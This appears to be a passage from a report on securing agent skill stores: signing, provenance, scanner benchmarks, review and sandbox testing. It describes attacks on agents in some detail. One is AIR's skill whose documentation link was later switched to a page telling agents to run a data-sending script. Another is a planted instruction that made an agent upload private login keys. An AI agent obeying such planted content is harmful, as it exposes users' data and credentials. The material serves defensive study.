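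A signature is useful only to someone who knows whose signature to expect. The skill's name is a poor guide because, as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out, anyone can call a skill "official", and the skill format does not reserve names. Stores need a way to connect an entry to a contributor, and the four main methods differ in who must be trusted.

**A platform login**, as on Stack Overflow for Agents, is the simplest way to record who contributed a solution. Stack Overflow's announcement shows the profile of an agent called JonnyFive, which lists its owner, Prashanth Chandrasekar, the owner's reputation of 101 points and the registration date. Readers can see which account is responsible for a post, but they have to trust the site, because a copy of the post carries no proof of its origin. ClawHub also relies on a login. Anyone whose GitHub account is above a minimum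 age can publish, so attackers can create many accounts and wait until they qualify.

**Short-lived certificates** let a contributor use a login to create a signature that others can verify outside the platform. The best-known example is Sigstore, a free public service for open-source software. The contributor's computer creates a new key pair, and the contributor logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the key to the contributor's email address and is valid for ten minutes. The computer signs the files, records the signature in Sigstore's public log and discards the secret key. Users can still verify the files years later, because the log proves that the signature was made within those ten minutes. SkillLedger applies this method to skills and by default refuses to install anything that fails the check. The user must still specify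 the expected address, since a criminal can get a valid certificate for an address that differs by one letter.

**A company root certificate** suits a business that publishes under its own name. NVIDIA has one for agent skills. Users download it once, and software on their machines then uses it to check the signature on each skill. The software doesn't need to contact NVIDIA's servers. The check is reliable only if the root certificate is genuine, because a user who installs a fake one will accept the forger's skills. NVIDIA describes its signing as a public experiment.

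cq uses **decentralised identifiers**, which the contributor's software creates from a key, so no company has to issue them. KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) keeps a signed history of every change of key. When contributors create an identifier, they also publish the hash of their next key. If someone steals the current key, the owner reveals the next one, and anyone can check it against the published hash. The thief can't do this without also stealing the next key. A chain of credentials connects the agent to the organisation that runs it, because cq's designers want to hold people and organisations accountable, not agents.

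| Scheme | Cost | What readers learn about the contributor | If someone steals the key or login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform login | An account | Public name and standing on the site | The thief can post as the owner until the platform locks the account |
| Short-lived certificate | No fee; a login when signing | An email address or code repository, permanently in a public log | An old key is useless after minutes; a stolen login allows new signatures, which the log exposes |
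| Company root certificate | Running and guarding a certificate system | The company's name; individual authors can stay private | The thief can sign as the company until it revokes the key; if the root is stolen, every user must replace it |
| Decentralised identifier | Looking after one's own keys, plus servers to record changes | A meaningless string, plus any credential that names an employer | The thief can sign until the owner switches keys; an owner who loses both keys has no help desk |

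For an individual with one fix to share, a platform login backed by a short-lived certificate looks like the best option, because the contributor has no long-term key to lose. Its drawback is that the contributor's email address stays public permanently, and some people will not want their employer or a rival to see which bugs they were working on.

KERI would let contributors use a pseudonym, but it requires more work from people who mostly do not want to manage keys, and cq's records don't yet provide that benefit. *Architecture* states that each promotion of a knowledge unit records the reviewer's decentralised identifier, yet the sample unit identifies both of its reviewers by what look like ordinary email addresses and has no field for a signature. Mozilla.ai has designed, but not built, a privacy layer that would let agents prove that an insight is valid without revealing the details.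 Whichever scheme a store chooses, it should follow cq in using identity to trace entries and in giving a well-known contributor's unit the same review as anyone else's.

### Provenance for text that an agent wrote

Users who know who signed an entry still don't know how it was produced. Software developers can record this with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google started and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. Its build levels describe how far a user can rely on the record of how a program was built from its source code. SLSA was not written for agents' text, but the same logic applies if the agent's session is treated as the build.

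| Level | For a program | For text from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No record | No record |
| 1 | A record states how someone built the program, but it may be wrong or forged | The contributor states the model, owner, session and approver, and readers take it on trust |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | The service that runs the agent makes and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own commands | The service also isolates sessions and keeps the signing key away from both agent and user |

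The third level matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. An agent can run commands and read files, so a hostile web page might trick it into signing something with a key it finds on the machine. Many coding agents run on the contributor's own computer, where the owner controls everything, so their entries could hardly rise above level 1.

Even a level 3 record would not prove that the agent wrote the solution. A user can dictate a paragraph and tell the agent to submit it word for word, and the record would still correctly name the model, the session and the owner. Nor can anyone check by repeating the process, because a model will often write something different the second time, whereas some programs can be rebuilt from the same source to give an identical file. SkillLedger offers level 3 provenance for skills, but this can at most establish which repository a folder came from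 and how someone packaged it, because the writing happened before that.

*Knowledge Units for Multi-Model Deliberation* (Farley, 2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to record the writing itself. It is an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It has no official standing, and this version expired on 8 October 2026. Farley uses "knowledge unit" more narrowly than cq does, to mean the answer to a question that several models have discussed.

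The discussion has three rounds. In the first, each model answers alone. In the second, the models criticise all the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and at least one model has to challenge the emerging consensus. In the third, another program sorts the claims into agreed, disputed and uncertain.

Every response gets a signature, so a discussion among four models produces nine: four in each of the first two rounds and one at the end. Software combines them into one hash, where H is SHA-256, a₁ to a₄ are the signatures from the first round, b₁ to b₄ those from the second, and c is the last:

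receipt = H( H(a₁a₂a₃a₄), H(b₁b₂b₃b₄), H(c) )

The service that ran the discussion signs this receipt. If someone later alters a response, its signature no longer verifies, and if they replace the signature, the receipt no longer matches. Farley argues that readers can therefore check the record without trusting the operator of the knowledge base. This is true for later changes, but a service that holds all the signing keys could invent the whole discussion and sign it. A signature from each model's own provider would be stronger evidence.

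The existing formats each record only part of what a reader would want to know:

| Question | cq's sample unit | Stack Overflow's agent profile | Farley's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote it? | Not recorded | Not shown | Every model that took part |
| Which owner? | An identifier, linked to an organisation by credentials | A named account | Only the signing service's key |
| Which session? | Not recorded | Not shown | Every signed response |
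| Who approved it? | A reviewer for each promotion | Not shown | No human approver |

The session transcript is the most sensitive item because it may contain a company's code or customers' data. A store could publish only the transcript's hash, and the contributor would keep the transcript and produce it if a dispute arose. The hash would then prove that nobody had edited the transcript since the hash was published.

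### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't show whether the advice in a knowledge unit is true, safe or current. A contributor who misread Stripe's reply can still sign the resulting unit, and the signature stays valid even if Stripe changes its service the next day.

Of these, currency is the easiest to improve, because the signed text can include an expiry date. In Farley's format, a unit counts as possibly stale after 90 days by default, 365 days if its subject is stable and 30 days if its subject changes quickly. An agent that honours the date will not rely on an answer for years, but the answer could still be outdated before it expires if Stripe changed its replies on the second day.

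Showing that a solution is true and safe requires other evidence. NVIDIA provides some of it in a skill card, a machine-readable file that lists the skill's developer, licence, dependencies, and known limitations and risks. In NVIDIA's example, a developer's delivery-scheduling agent needs a skill for cuOpt, the company's route-planning software. The developer can learn from the card who wrote the skill, what it accesses and whether anyone has tested the underlying planner on real routing problems. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" if it has catalogued, scanned, signed and documented it, but standard measurements of how often such skills complete their tasks are still to come.

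ClawHub's Skill Cards follow the same specification. OpenClaw says the registry checks the publisher and origin itself instead of copying the publisher's description. This makes it harder to lie about where a skill came from, but an accurate card can still list an account that a criminal opened to publish the skill.

### The skill whose link changed

On 22 June 2026 the security firm AIR, which later identified the repositories behind TrojanPony, published *The Story of Skills*. In this report, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described an experiment that showed how an attacker can change what a skill does without changing the skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraced the experiment from the report and the public files.

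AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which agents used to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The firm says the preparation took less than an hour. In the skill, AIR instructed the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's programming kit, treat it as the "ground truth", install the kit if it was missing and spare the user the technical details. A careful author might give the same instructions for any new tool. The only problem was that the documentation address was on stitch-design.ai, a domain AIR owned, instead of Google's site.

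At first the link led to the genuine documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Public records support part of this. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit displayed on skills.sh, rated a copy of the skill safe and described AIR's address as the vendor's own domain. On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed the version in the GitHub collection.

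Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told agents to download and run a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the number, and AIR had a reason to exaggerate the danger because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method could work even if the true number is smaller. Hoppe found the skill's file still online in September.

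None of the protections above would have stopped the switch. If AIR had signed the skill, the signature would have stayed valid because the signed files never changed. The log would have shown one accurate entry, and Workloft's nightly check would have raised no alarm. A signature does not cover anything an agent fetches later, including web pages, scripts, the newest version of a package and instructions a server sends at run time.

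Attackers already make heavy use of this gap. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills for OpenClaw, found that 69.6% of them fetched outside material and ran it. Honest authors also write skills that fetch outside material. A security check that Tessl displays flagged a skill from Apache Airflow, a well-known open-source project, because it reads design proposals and code changes from the project's own sites while it works. That skill exists to read current material, so a store that banned all fetching would lose useful entries.

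A store can ask contributors to sign as much as possible of what their solution relies on. For AIR's skill, the author could have copied the installation instructions into the folder and named one exact version of the programming kit, with its hash. A reviewer would then have seen everything the agent was going to follow. The copy would become outdated when the kit changed, but the contributor could sign a new one, and each change would go through review.

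If a page has to stay outside the entry, the entry can include the page's hash. Farley's format does this for every source behind an answer and treats a unit as possibly stale when a source no longer matches its hash. An agent that fetched AIR's page and compared hashes before reading it would have found the mismatch. But it would also find a mismatch whenever Google edited the real documentation, even to correct a spelling mistake. Comparing hashes therefore works well for installation scripts and fixed releases, but badly for pages that change every week.

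Neither measure works for a live source such as a price list or a forum, whose contents nobody can know in advance. A reviewer can approve the address and check who owns it, which would have exposed stitch-design.ai, but the owner can publish something else afterward. The agent has to treat the content as untrusted every time it reads it, even if a trusted contributor signed the skill that sent it there.

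## Screening a contribution before it is published

A malicious skill can have a valid signature, so a store also has to examine what each entry contains. Most stores begin with checks that read the entry without running it, which is usually faster and doesn't set off any harmful code inside.

### What each kind of check can find

Suppose someone submits a skill for Stripe payments with an instruction to send the shop's configuration file to an outside address.

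Pattern rules search files for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. They take a fraction of a second and give the same result every time. But a legitimate payment skill has to read the user's Stripe key and send it to Stripe, which a rule can easily flag as theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that three scanner rules regularly raise this false alarm. A fourth rule of the same type found a real problem, so the maintainers can't ignore such alarms.

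Antivirus services compare files with known malware. Google's VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines with records of suspicious web addresses. It works best on previously reported malware, but a newly written instruction for an agent to send away a configuration file matches nothing on record.

A language model can read that sentence and recognise that taking payments doesn't require it. It can also compare the skill's description with its scripts. Each skill takes seconds or minutes to check, and another model may reach a different conclusion.

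Filters for private data look for names, passwords and access keys that a contributor has left in an entry. OpenClaw and NVIDIA removed 387 values that looked like secrets from a copy of ClawHub's public skills before releasing it for research. In cq's design, the filter for private data also looks for signs of vendor bias. Wilson leaves the search for private data to software, arguing that regulators don't consider people reliable at recognising personal data when they review many entries quickly.

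A human reviewer can consider all of this together, but takes far longer than any of the programs.

### How ClawHub's screening developed

In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). After the ClawHavoc malicious-skill campaign, OpenClaw added a VirusTotal scan, described in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). ClawHub computed each skill's hash, looked it up in VirusTotal's database, and uploaded the skill for analysis if there was no match. It approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a clean one had become malicious.

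OpenClaw told publishers that the scan would run after publication, so users could install a malicious skill before the scan finished. By the end of May, ClawHub had begun screening skills before adding them to the catalogue. Three scanners examined each skill: VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses rules and a language model to look for risks in a skill's instructions and requested access. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then gave the three results, along with the skill's origin and moderation context, to another language model, which rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

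In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the page that explains the checks to users, also listed A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. By late November, the page no longer listed VirusTotal. It gives no reason, so ClawHub may have stopped using VirusTotal or may only have stopped displaying its results.

Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects every skill that contains one until Tencent fixes the problem. Other stores could copy this rule, because a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe if the scanner couldn't read part of it.

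Users see an audit status and a risk level. "Pass" means the audit found nothing above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings first, "Warn" signals a serious concern, and "Malicious" means nobody should install the skill. The risk level shows how much power a skill has when it works as intended. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account might get "Review" and medium risk even if nothing is wrong with it.

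The main test, which OpenClaw calls coherence, is whether a skill's name, description and requested access fit its contents. AIR's brand-landingpage skill would probably have done well on it, because a skill for building web pages could reasonably consult a design tool's documentation.

### Three scanners on the same skills

*ClawHub Security Signals*, a May 2026 paper by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compares the three scanners' results for 67,453 public skills. ClawHub's final verdict was clean for 41,743, suspicious for 25,504 and malicious for 206.

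| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Share of "suspicious" skills | Share of "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Pattern rules | 4,434 | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

More than half the skills in the registry, 35,600, had a flag from at least one of the three scanners. Only 468, or 0.69% of the registry, had flags from all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one.

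The 81.9% figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry, so the other scanners were bound to miss most of the skills it flagged. Of the 29,153 skills with a single flag, 26,527 were flagged by SkillSpector. VirusTotal and the pattern rules are easier to compare, because each flagged about 5,000 skills. They still agreed on very little, with 586 skills flagged by both when about 340 would be expected by chance.

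The checks disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, the pattern rules look for risky commands and exposed keys, and SkillSpector looks at what the skill would allow an agent to do. For example, one skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files through a session the user already has open. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's verdict was clean because the skill openly describes what it does.

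In the last two columns of the table, SkillSpector flags a much smaller share of malicious skills (6.8%) than of suspicious ones. *ClawHub Security Signals* attributes the gap to malware usually being in bundled code, which VirusTotal scans, while SkillSpector mainly examines instructions and requested access. That is plausible, but the 6.8% is weak evidence for it because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all of the other 14. Across the whole registry, it had results for about 98% of skills. The study doesn't establish why so many results were missing for the malicious skills, or what SkillSpector would have found in them.

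A bigger weakness is that a language model, GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases, decided which skills counted as suspicious or malicious. Its input included the scanners' results, and SkillSpector also relies partly on a model, so agreement between SkillSpector and the verdicts may only show that two models reason alike. The study acknowledges that none of the percentages in the table measures accuracy, and warns that a different model could change which skills count as clean or suspicious.

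Wang and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the model it uses. They ran their own detector, MALSKILLS, with five models on the same 200 skills. Depending on the model, it caught between 70% and 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 5% and 24% of the harmless ones.

ClawHub's "malicious" label also covers more than malware. For example, it includes a browser skill that advertises ways around websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills labeled malicious, and for those the model relied on other information, such as the skill's origin. The collection includes skills that people have verified as malicious, but the first release left out those human labels. OpenClaw has since released ClawScan as an open tool with ClawHub's production settings, so outsiders can repeat the screening,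 but they still need the human labels to find out which scanner was right.

### How scanners perform when the answers are known

Researchers have built collections of skills known to be malicious or harmless. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on three of these collections, and the table shows the results for two. MalSkillBench has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The other has the 157 real attacks that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, plus 299 harmless skills. SkillLite is the team's own scanner.

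| Scanner | MalSkillBench: caught | MalSkillBench: wrongly flagged | Real attacks: caught | Real attacks: wrongly flagged | Seconds per skill (MalSkillBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 25.7% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.1 |
| Cisco, with a model | 90.7% | 46.0% | 81.5% | 26.4% | 26.6 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 47.8% | 20.7% | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.3 |
| SkillSpector, with a model | 63.8% | 27.2% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 12.4 |
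| Tencent's A.I.G | 91.1% | 23.0% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 97.1 |
| SkillLite | 86.9% | 5.1% | 73.7% | 4.8% | 27.4 |

The scanners that used only rules finished in under a second but missed most of the real attacks. With a model, Cisco's scanner caught far more of them, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. SkillSpector with a model flagged malicious and harmless skills at almost the same rate in the second collection, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart.

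Ou and colleagues used small, cheap models, and the stronger ones that ClawHub runs probably do better. But stronger models still raise false alarms. With GPT-5.3-Codex, Cisco's scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports a test on another collection, in which it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 54%.

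*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources, found a similar trade-off. Detectors trained on examples caught most attacks but also flagged harmless skills of unfamiliar kinds. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) points out that benchmark scores don't explain why a scanner fails. To find the limits of scanning without a model, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, made 266 malicious skills, most of them by planting attacks in real ones, and ran five kinds of automatic test on each. The tests caught 93% of the skills that sent data to outsiders, 42% of those that used prompt injection and none of the 11 that damaged the user's files. Legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands to delete files, so a rule against those commands would flag many harmless skills.

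Chen and colleagues suggest using these cheap tests to choose which skills a model reads. The tests process more than 100 skills a second, while a model processes about one. Sending the model only about 2% of skills would cut costs roughly fiftyfold. But the model would never read the skills that damage files, because they score low on the tests. A store that adopts this plan should also send the model every skill that can delete files, along with a random sample of low-scoring skills.

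All of these results probably overstate how well the scanners work, because a determined attacker can disguise a skill well enough to evade many of them.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones, a better combination than any in the table above. How many of its alarms are true depends on how common malicious skills are. If p is the malicious share of the registry, the share of alarms that are true is:

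0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

The next table applies this to 100,000 skills at two rates from earlier studies: the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in two registries, and the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

| Per 100,000 skills | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Caught | 144 | 10,800 |
| Missed | 16 | 1,200 |
| Harmless skills wrongly flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
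| Share of alarms that are true | 6.7% | 86% |

At the lower rate there are more than 600 harmless skills for every malicious one, so even a small error rate produces about 14 false alarms for each true one. The scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills if half of its alarms were to be true.

A store's response to a flagged skill should therefore depend on how common malicious skills are at the time. During an attack like ClawHavoc, the store can reasonably hide every flagged skill immediately and let the authors appeal, but when few skills are malicious, that policy would mostly hide honest people's work.

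Benchmarks hide this problem because malicious skills are so common in them. They make up about 77% of MaliciousSkillBench and half of Wang and colleagues' test set. On that test set, 95% of the alarms from the detector MALSKILLS were correct. When the team scanned 150,108 registry skills, only 65% of the detector's 620 alarms were correct.

The drop would have been much larger if MALSKILLS had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the registries, as it did in the test set. That rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The test set used popular skills, which may be harder to judge than average ones. A store can't rely on a benchmark to predict its own false alarms, so it has to check a sample of the flagged skills by hand.

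Acting only when two scanners agree would reduce false alarms but let through most attacks. ClawHub's pattern rules flagged 26 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so blocking only skills that both VirusTotal and the pattern rules flagged would have stopped at most those 26.

### How much people can review

Reviewing ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills at ten minutes each would take one person about 4,250 hours, or roughly two and a half years of work. Reviewing the 206 malicious skills would take about 34 hours.

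Ten minutes is an assumption. It is reasonable for a typical suspicious skill, whose instruction file has about 5,600 characters (some 900 words), but far too short for a skill that comes with a large project. Wang and colleagues excluded one group of known malicious skills from their test set partly because the repositories, which averaged more than 4,000 files, were too big to check by hand.

Careful review also takes more than one person. Two researchers independently examined every skill in MALSKILLS's 620 alarms, and a third, more experienced researcher settled their disagreements. Applying the same procedure to ClawHub's suspicious skills would take at least 8,500 hours, and authors would keep publishing new versions in the meantime.

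Stores therefore have to choose which contributions people review. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's written instructions and sends only the high scorers to a human reviewer. The detector doesn't examine bundled code, so a store would need another tool for that.

ClawHub combines automatic checks with reports from users and review by its staff. OpenClaw treats a warning sign as a reason to look at a skill, not as proof of abuse. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may hide a publisher's skills while it investigates a severe finding, and can restore them if the finding was wrong. A publisher whose skill was blocked can download the scan results, fix the problem and submit a new version.

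### What a reviewer's approval means

According to Wilson, human reviewers in cq offer "legitimacy", meaning they judge whether a unit looks correct, safe and useful to others. They do not verify what the agent observed, because they can't recreate the conditions it was working in.

Wilson argues that Stack Overflow and Wikipedia apply the same standard to what people write. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because agents act on what they read much faster than people do.

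Wilson proposes giving reviewers two or three units at a time, at natural breaks in their work, to keep them from tiring. New contributors could propose units but not review them, and nobody could review their own. Reviewers would lose privileges if users often flagged the units they had approved.

Earlier, when an agent proposes a unit, the developer decides whether to save it and can approve it with one click. Mozilla.ai worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's decision over one's own judgement. A developer who clicks without reading could share a password or a customer's details.

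Mozilla.ai's post *First Line of Defense for cq* proposes using VIBE✓, a checklist developed by Lauren Mushro, a specialist in responsible AI at the Bank of Montreal. Before the developer sees a proposed unit, software checks what the unit might expose, whether its effects could differ from its purpose, what its author may have overlooked, and how it handles unusual cases. The software then rates the unit as clean, a soft concern or a hard finding. It gives a one-line reason for a soft concern and a safer rewrite for a hard finding, and the developer makes the final decision. In one of the post's examples, a unit about a database timeout would have revealed the address of an internal server.

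The checklist gives developers a reason to stop and read, but it may also encourage them to trust machines too readily, which it is meant to prevent. Mozilla.ai advises against automating the first two questions because they need human judgement, yet cq's software makes the first assessment on all four. A developer who already trusts machines too readily may accept a "clean" assessment without checking it. Mozilla.ai admits that a developer with a deadline may still approve units without scrutiny, and its post reports no test of whether the checklist changes what people approve.

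### Open registries and curated catalogues

A store can reduce its screening work by accepting fewer entries. Chainguard, a software security company, announced a curated catalogue of skills in March 2026. Techzine reports that the company collects skills, checks them against security and quality rules, and fixes problems before developers can use the skills. Chainguard checks each skill again when an update appears.

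A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each skill could read a catalogue of 1,000 skills in about 167 hours, but would need nearly a century of full-time work to read the million skills on skills.sh.

Curators make mistakes too, and users may check a skill less carefully when a curator has approved it. AIR's skill got past the maintainers of a GitHub collection, and rechecking updates to the skill would not have revealed that the content behind its link was later switched. Curators can also favour their own products or take weeks to accept an urgent fix. Chainguard's warnings about open registries may be correct, but the company sells an alternative to them.

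Curation suits skills better than knowledge units. A skill can run code with the user's permissions, and a fairly small catalogue can cover the most common tasks. Knowledge units are often most valuable when they describe something only a few people have encountered, and a curator would have trouble judging those or might never receive them. For units, open submission with good filters makes more sense, as long as agents don't treat publication as proof that the advice is true.

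A registry could also let anyone publish but allow agents to install skills on their own only from a smaller, reviewed section. For anything else, the agent would have to ask its user first.

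## Running a contribution in a sandbox to see what it does and whether it works

A store can also run an entry in a sandbox to help determine whether it does harm and whether it solves the stated problem. Either result is a poor guide to the other. TrojanPony's cloned skills worked as advertised while they installed malware, and an honest note about an old version of a library can be harmless but useless.

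A tester can find out whether a fix works by looking for one expected result under stated conditions. To find harm, the tester has to look for anything the fix shouldn't do, including under conditions an attacker chose because testers rarely create them.

### Testing a fix step by step

Suppose someone submits a skill that stops a shop's program from recording rejected Stripe payments as paid. A tester could check it in seven steps:

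1. State the claim so that it can turn out to be false, and name the software versions it applies to.
2. Rebuild the environment in a fresh container with those versions.
3. Reproduce the failure without the skill. If the program already handles rejected payments correctly, the result is "not reproduced", and the test ends there.
4. Start again from the same state and give the agent the skill, changing nothing else.
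5. Check that the failure is gone and that nothing else broke. A program that refused every payment would also stop recording rejected ones as paid.
6. Watch files, network connections and credentials during every run, including the runs without the skill.
7. Sign the result. This produces an attestation, a signed statement that a named test took place, with the skill's hash, the software versions, the model, the number of runs and the outcome.

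*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses much of this procedure to measure how much skills help agents. Each task comes with a container, fixed data, automatic tests and a reference solution, which must pass the tests to show that the task can be solved. Agents attempt each task with and without skills, in a new container each time.

The versions in the last step also matter for the test itself. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the instructions, skills or environments of some SkillsBench tasks have since changed, so scores from different releases are not directly comparable.

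### How many clean runs are enough

Some faults appear only now and then. Suppose the shop's program fails in 30% of runs. One clean run after the fix proves little, because 70% of runs were clean before it. If the fix does nothing and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.7ⁿ:

| Clean runs in a row | Chance if the fix does nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
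| 8 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 4.0% |

If a fault appears in about 30% of runs, it takes nine runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A fault that appears in 10% of runs takes 29, and one that appears in 1% takes 299.

The 4% is the chance that a useless fix passes the test, not the chance that a fix that passed is useless. If contributors submitted 100 useless fixes for such faults, a store that published only the fixes that passed would still publish about four of them. The 30% is also an estimate. A fault that caused three failures in ten runs might really appear in only 10% of runs, and then nine clean runs would happen by luck 39% of the time. It is therefore worth running the program many times without the fix first, to measure the failure rate more accurately.

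### Watching for harm

*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that raises an alarm when an agent reads credentials, changes files outside its workspace, runs programs from untrusted places, gains extra privileges or contacts unknown web addresses. In one test, a planted instruction made the agent run a script before reporting its results. The script uploaded the user's private login keys and then carried out the validation the task required. A tester who checked only the result would have missed the theft, but the tool raised two alarms, one for reading the keys and one for contacting the address.

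A sandbox that blocks dangerous actions can hide evidence, because later steps that depend on a blocked action never run. For testing, it is better to supply fake keys and let the agent send them to a server the tester controls.

The agent's own account of the run is weak evidence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compares that account with records of system activity, network traffic and file changes. If an agent reports that it refused to send a file, that doesn't prove the skill caused any attempt to send it.

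The agent would also have taken some harmless-looking actions without the skill. *SkillSentry* therefore runs each task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one that contains a decoy, such as a fake password file. It counts against the skill only completed actions that appear when the skill is present and that the advertised task doesn't need.

For example, a skill called oura-briefing was documented as asking for confirmation before deleting temporary files. A model that only read the skill classified it as normal. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation, and the skill deleted files anyway. Without the skill, the decoys stayed in place.

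SkillSentry reads the code first to decide which decoys to create. Without that step, it caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one collection and 4% in another. These percentages fit samples of about 25 malicious skills, so they may represent two skills and one skill. Even so, the low rates are plausible, because random tasks rarely set off a hidden attack. If SkillSentry can't carry out a necessary test, it reports "unresolved" instead of treating the skill as safe.

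Running a skill in a sandbox takes about two minutes and roughly 188,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, so it makes sense to begin with checks that use less time and fewer tokens. *Automating Skill Acquisition through Large-Scale Mining of Open-Source Agentic Repositories* (Bi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four stages: a pattern scan, a model's comparison of the skill's purpose with its instructions, a sandbox run, and a check of the permissions the skill uses. The paper doesn't measure how well these stages work. Its sandbox has no network access, so an attack like ClawHavoc, which downloads its malware, might never start.

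*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) runs a skill in the sandbox only if its own first check and an independent marketplace scanner have both flagged it. It classifies the skill as malicious only if the log shows a specific harmful action. These requirements protect honest skill authors, but scanners agree so rarely that many malicious skills would never reach the sandbox.

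### How MalSkillBench verified its attacks

Of the 3,944 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model that no longer refuses harmful requests generated the other 3,214 by planting known attack patterns in ordinary skills.

A coding agent loaded each generated skill in a container and received a request that matched the skill's harmless description. Software recorded the actions of the agent and every program it started for up to six minutes. The skill passed if the record contained a sign of the intended behaviour listed in advance, such as a connection to the attacker's address, or if a second model judged with at least 70% confidence that the behaviour had occurred. The generator could rewrite a failed skill up to three times. After any rewrites, 94.5% of attacks through code passed, compared with 75.8% of those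 through prompt injection.

The collection is only partly "runtime-verified", as the team calls it. Two researchers confirmed the ClawHub skills by reviewing their code and instructions. A prompt injection also counted as verified if the agent noticed it and refused to follow it, so some of the verified attacks never succeeded.

The team then tested 12 scanner configurations on these skills and on 4,000 popular ones presumed harmless. The best overall, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones, or 23%. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner collapses on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of those attacks. The table shows four of the other configurations.

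| Scanner | Caught, all malicious skills | Caught, ClawHub skills only | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the ClawHub skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Its overall result looks excellent because 87% of the skills delivered malware in much the same way, and two accounts had uploaded 81% of the skills. A store that chose its scanner based on one large campaign could easily choose one that misses the next campaign.

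SkillSentry, which runs the skills, caught 94.7% of MalSkillBench's malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. That is a much better balance, but the collection favours tools that run the skills. MalSkillBench discarded generated attacks that left no sign within six minutes, which a sandbox would be most likely to miss.

### Checking the log against what changed

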